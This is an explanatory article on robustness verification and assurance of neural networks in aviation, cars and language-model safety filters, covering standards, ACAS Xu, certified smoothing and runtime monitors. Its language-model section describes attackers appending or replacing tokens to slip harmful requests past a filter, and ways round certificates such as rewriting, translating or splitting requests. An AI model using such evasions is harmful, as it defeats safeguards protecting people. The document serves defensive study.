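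Other researchers combine a profile with proofs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe output, given a distribution of inputs. On the ACAS Xu networks, its bounds were mostly tighter than those of an earlier tool, ProbStar, while a branch-and-bound method timed out on every case. All the methods compared filtered out regions with a probability below 10⁻⁵, which is far too coarse for a target near 10⁻⁹.

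For images, the profile is the harder part. An engineer can measure a sensor's noise, and a certificate can then cover nearly all of it. If a CIFAR-10 image has a certified ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.1 grey levels leaves the certified region only about once in a billion times. But no dataset is large enough to measure the frequency of a scene that a camera records once in a billion frames.

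### What official documents ask for in late 2026

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that a neural network is robust. It leaves the user to choose the required radius.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but it gives no radius, norm or failure rate. Technical standards are meant to supply those details.

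These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Aircraft come under separate rules. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for applying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

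In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) expects developers to show that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain", test its robustness, and link the results to the aircraft's safety assessment. They should also monitor the system in use for data drift and unexpected behaviour. The paper gives no minimum radius, but EASA insists that AI must not lower existing safety expectations and that simply placing a human in the loop is not enough.

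Formal methods have a recognised place in safety-critical deployment. In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a study of a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. Verifiers and supporting statistical methods provided evidence about the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The application was relatively undemanding, because ground crews use the estimates for maintenance and no aircraft relies on them in flight. Even so, the study concluded that the tools need further development to handle networks with many inputs.

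The aviation industry is writing its own standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it has no effect on safety. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, the first edition will cover software only up to level C. It will apply only to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, and it leaves out information security. The two organisations had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

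### A small controller: ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for every situation and stored it in lookup tables of several gigabytes. Its neural networks are a compressed replacement for those tables.

The network has only five inputs, each with a known range, and the table defines the correct answer everywhere, so a verifier can check the whole operating range instead of small regions around a few test inputs. Verifiers entered in competitions already settle each standard question about these networks in under two minutes.

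Such checks are necessary because the networks copy the tables poorly in states that require an avoidance manoeuvre. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that they match the table in only about 57 to 70 per cent of those states. A turn that differs from the table's need not cause a collision, but the table's safety case does not cover it. High average accuracy can hide the problem, since the networks do much better in states where no manoeuvre is needed.

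Safety Nets solve this by keeping part of the table. The method divides the input range into boxes along the table's grid lines, and a verifier checks whether the network's possible advice in each box agrees with the table (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026). The system can then use the network where the check succeeds and the stored entries elsewhere, so it provably follows the table over the whole range.

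For the example network, let both inputs range from −1 to 1, and divide this input region into 16 squares with sides of 1/2. Suppose the table gives class A to the left of x1 = 1/2 and class B to the right. Apart from ties on the edges, the network agrees with the table in 14 squares. In the other two, where x1 is between 0 and 1/2 and x2 is either above 1/2 or below −1/2, the network's slanted decision boundary cuts off a corner. The system stores the table's answer for those two squares and uses the network for the rest.

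The stored entries use up some of the memory that the network saved, and they complicate the system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* therefore treats the network's design as a problem of minimising the combined size of the network and the stored entries.

Proving that the network follows the table does not show that aircraft will avoid each other, because that depends on a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this loop by working backwards from collisions. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant and ideal manoeuvres, and an intruder that flies straight, they found an early prototype of the networks unsafe. With real sensors and less predictable intruders, the analysis has to cover more possibilities.

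Verifiers can also find faults in controllers that were not trained to copy a table. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a study of a Boeing collision avoidance network that had learned by trial and error. The verifier Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

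Cofer, of Collins Aerospace, argues that simple networks of this kind could eventually qualify even for level A. Their inputs would have to be a small number of sensor readings with fixed limits. The developer would also have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour, through formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Another option is to round every input to the nearest point in the training data, so that the network receives only inputs the developer has already checked.

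### A network that reads camera images

A network that recognises obstacles in a car's camera images cannot be proved correct over its whole input range, because no table defines the correct answer for every possible image. The available proofs concern small changes to particular images.

Randomised smoothing supports the strongest such claims for large networks, but the certificates apply only if the car runs the smoothed classifier. At 30 frames a second, a vote over 100 noisy copies of each frame takes 3,000 network evaluations a second. Certifying each frame with 100,000 copies would take three million.

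A manufacturer is therefore more likely to certify a sample of images before release and use a short vote on the road. The certified share of the sample estimates what proportion of new images of the same kind would resist small changes, without showing which ones. The short vote may sometimes abstain.

Sampling can show how often ordinary disturbances cause errors if engineers can simulate them realistically. If three million independent simulated frames with blur, rain or sensor noise produce no error, the failure probability is below one in a million at 95 per cent confidence. A rate just under that limit would still mean one wrong frame about every nine hours of driving. A single wrong frame may do no harm if the car tracks objects over a second or more, but fog or low sun can cause the same error in every frame.

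Attacks are useful for testing hazards that no certificate covers, such as a patch stuck on a road sign. Engineers can print a patch generated by an attack and check whether the car misclassifies the sign. Even if it doesn't, a different patch may still cause an error.

Cofer notes that image recognition is the task deep networks do best and the one where they are hardest to verify. He suggests measuring coverage by scenario rather than by pixel. A script would describe a scene, such as a runway at dusk with an aircraft on it, and a program would render it as labelled images. Engineers could then track which combinations of conditions they have tested. This is a more meaningful check than counting activated neurons, because a few tests can activate every neuron in a network.

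Together, these methods can support a claim such as "small disturbances rarely matter in conditions like those we tested", but they do not prove that the network recognises every obstacle. For aircraft, Cofer concludes that complex networks of this kind cannot yet meet the objectives for the highest assurance levels.

### Language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so a radius has to count changed or added tokens instead of measuring changes in pixel values. A model that writes free text also has no fixed set of classes, so most certificates are for classifiers, such as a filter that decides whether a request is harmful.

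Verifiers cannot handle networks close to the size of the language model itself. The transformers in the 2025 verification contest had about 70,000 parameters, while large language models have billions.

Some certificates avoid this problem by treating the filter as a black box. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, considered an attacker who adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request so that the filter misses it. Their method, erase-and-check, works as follows:

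1. Run the filter on the whole request.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the request if the filter finds any of these versions harmful.

One of the versions is the attacker's original request. If the filter classifies that request as harmful, adding up to d tokens to the end cannot get it through. For d = 20, the method runs the filter only 21 times.

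The number of checks rises quickly if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. To cover three scattered tokens in a request of 100, the method must check 166,751 versions. Each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a harmless request. If the filter wrongly rejects 1 per cent of harmless versions and its errors are independent, 21 checks reject 19 per cent of harmless requests. In practice the errors are correlated, so the share is probably lower.

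To cover replaced tokens, a filter can use a form of smoothing that Levine and Feizi introduced for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019). It classifies many copies of the text, each with only k of its n tokens visible, and takes a vote. If an attacker replaces c tokens, a random copy shows none of them with probability

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

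where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Those copies are the same as before, so only the others can change their votes.

Suppose 10 of 100 tokens are visible and 95 per cent of copies vote "harmful". Replacing five tokens affects 41.6 per cent of copies, so at least 53.4 per cent still vote "harmful" and the decision does not change. With six tokens, the guaranteed share falls to 47.2 per cent, less than a majority, so the certificate fails. A certificate for five tokens therefore requires a filter that is nearly always right when it sees only a tenth of the text.

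Neither certificate covers an attacker who rewrites the whole request, translates it, or spreads it over several messages. The certificates also don't show that the filter recognises harmful requests, or that the language model will behave well after the filter accepts a request. They can rule out one family of attacks on a filter, but a safety case for the whole system has to rely mainly on testing with attacks, monitoring, and limits on what the model can do.

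### Where to spend the effort

Researchers disagree about which kind of evidence deserves the most effort. Kaulen and colleagues, who organise the verification contest, call formal guarantees essential for certifying safety-critical systems. Only a proof can rule out a failure too rare for any test to find, and for a network with five inputs, a proof takes little compute.

Proofs are much harder to obtain for large networks. Cullen and colleagues note that deterministic methods require major changes to training, restrict the network's design and use more memory as the network grows. These changes can also reduce accuracy, as they did for the 1-Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. This matters for safety because a car that fails to recognise ordinary pedestrians is more dangerous than one with a few adversarial examples that nobody exploits.

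Webb and colleagues prefer to measure how often a network fails under realistic disturbances. This suits a system that has to handle weather and worn sensors rather than deliberate attacks, and it works for networks of any size.

Other engineers assume that the network will sometimes fail, attack it to learn how it fails, and build safeguards around it. Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion supports this approach, because they found no way to validate extremely high reliability in complex software and urged engineers to take that into account. The safety case then depends mostly on the safeguards, so they need strong evidence of their own.

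These views conflict less once the network and its hazards are known. Proof suits a small controller best, because it is computationally feasible and there is already a table or rule to prove. For a camera network, a manufacturer gains more from realistic statistics and an independent safeguard than from a slightly larger certified radius. If attackers are a serious concern, the manufacturer also needs to test the network with strong attacks and, where the loss of accuracy is acceptable, use smoothing.

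### Attacks first, then proofs

The methods work well in sequence because an attack and a proof settle opposite cases. A typical workflow for one network is:

1. Define the operating range, the permitted changes and the required radius.
2. Run random samples and attacks. Any adversarial example within the radius settles that case as unsafe.
3. Try a fast bound, such as CROWN, on the cases that survive.
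4. Run branch and bound on those that remain.
5. Treat the undecided cases as unsafe, and assign them to a safeguard or count them in the bound on the failure rate.

The verifier NNV follows a similar order. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it first tries a fixed number of simulated inputs, then two increasingly tight relaxations, and finally an exact analysis where possible. Attacking first saves time because a verifier cannot prove an unsafe region safe, however long it runs. In the 2025 contest, the winner found a counterexample for 42 per cent of the questions it settled.

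Chiu, Zhang and colleagues evaluated an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 radius of 32/255. Misclassification and the attack together ruled out 36.5 per cent of the images, proofs covered 49 per cent, and 14.5 per cent remained undecided. Without the attack, the correctly classified images it broke would also have been undecided, and nobody could have told which undecided images were unsafe.

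If the developer retrains the network to remove the adversarial examples, the whole sequence has to start again. Keeping some attacks out of training also helps, so that the final test includes attacks the network was not trained to resist.

### Runtime monitors and redundancy

Safeguards can also act while the system is running. Cofer describes a demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a way to avoid an intruding aircraft. A separate program predicted the aircraft's path under each plan, compared it with the intruder's predicted path, and chose a plan. One scenario tested this arrangement with an intentionally defective network.

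With such a design, engineers have to prove that the selector and the backup are correct, and both can be much simpler than the network. The network then affects mainly how well the system performs, as long as the selector detects its dangerous plans in time. This works for flight paths because a short calculation can check them. It is harder for perception because no simple program can check that an image contains no pedestrian.

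Perception systems can instead use a monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data. Such a monitor may catch fog or a dirty lens, which certificates rarely cover. But if it raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of frames at 30 frames a second, the car gets one about every three seconds. An adversarial example may also look normal enough to pass.

A certificate can also serve as a monitor. Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable information a certificate gives a user is its absence, which can serve as a warning. A 1-Lipschitz network can check every frame for a missing certificate with almost no extra computation. However, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the largest such network correctly classified and certified only 41 per cent of ImageNet photographs, so the backup might have to handle up to 59 per cent of them.

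Running several networks and comparing their answers helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each of two networks fails only on a tenth of those. Each network then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together once in a million. But because both fail only on hard inputs, they fail together once in 10,000, even if their failures are independent among those inputs.

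Littlewood and Strigini describe how separate software teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Neural networks trained on similar data have the same problem, and an adversarial example made for one often works on another. Pairing a camera network with a radar or laser scanner is better than pairing it with a second camera network, because darkness or a printed patch that causes errors in the camera network usually doesn't change the other sensor's measurements.
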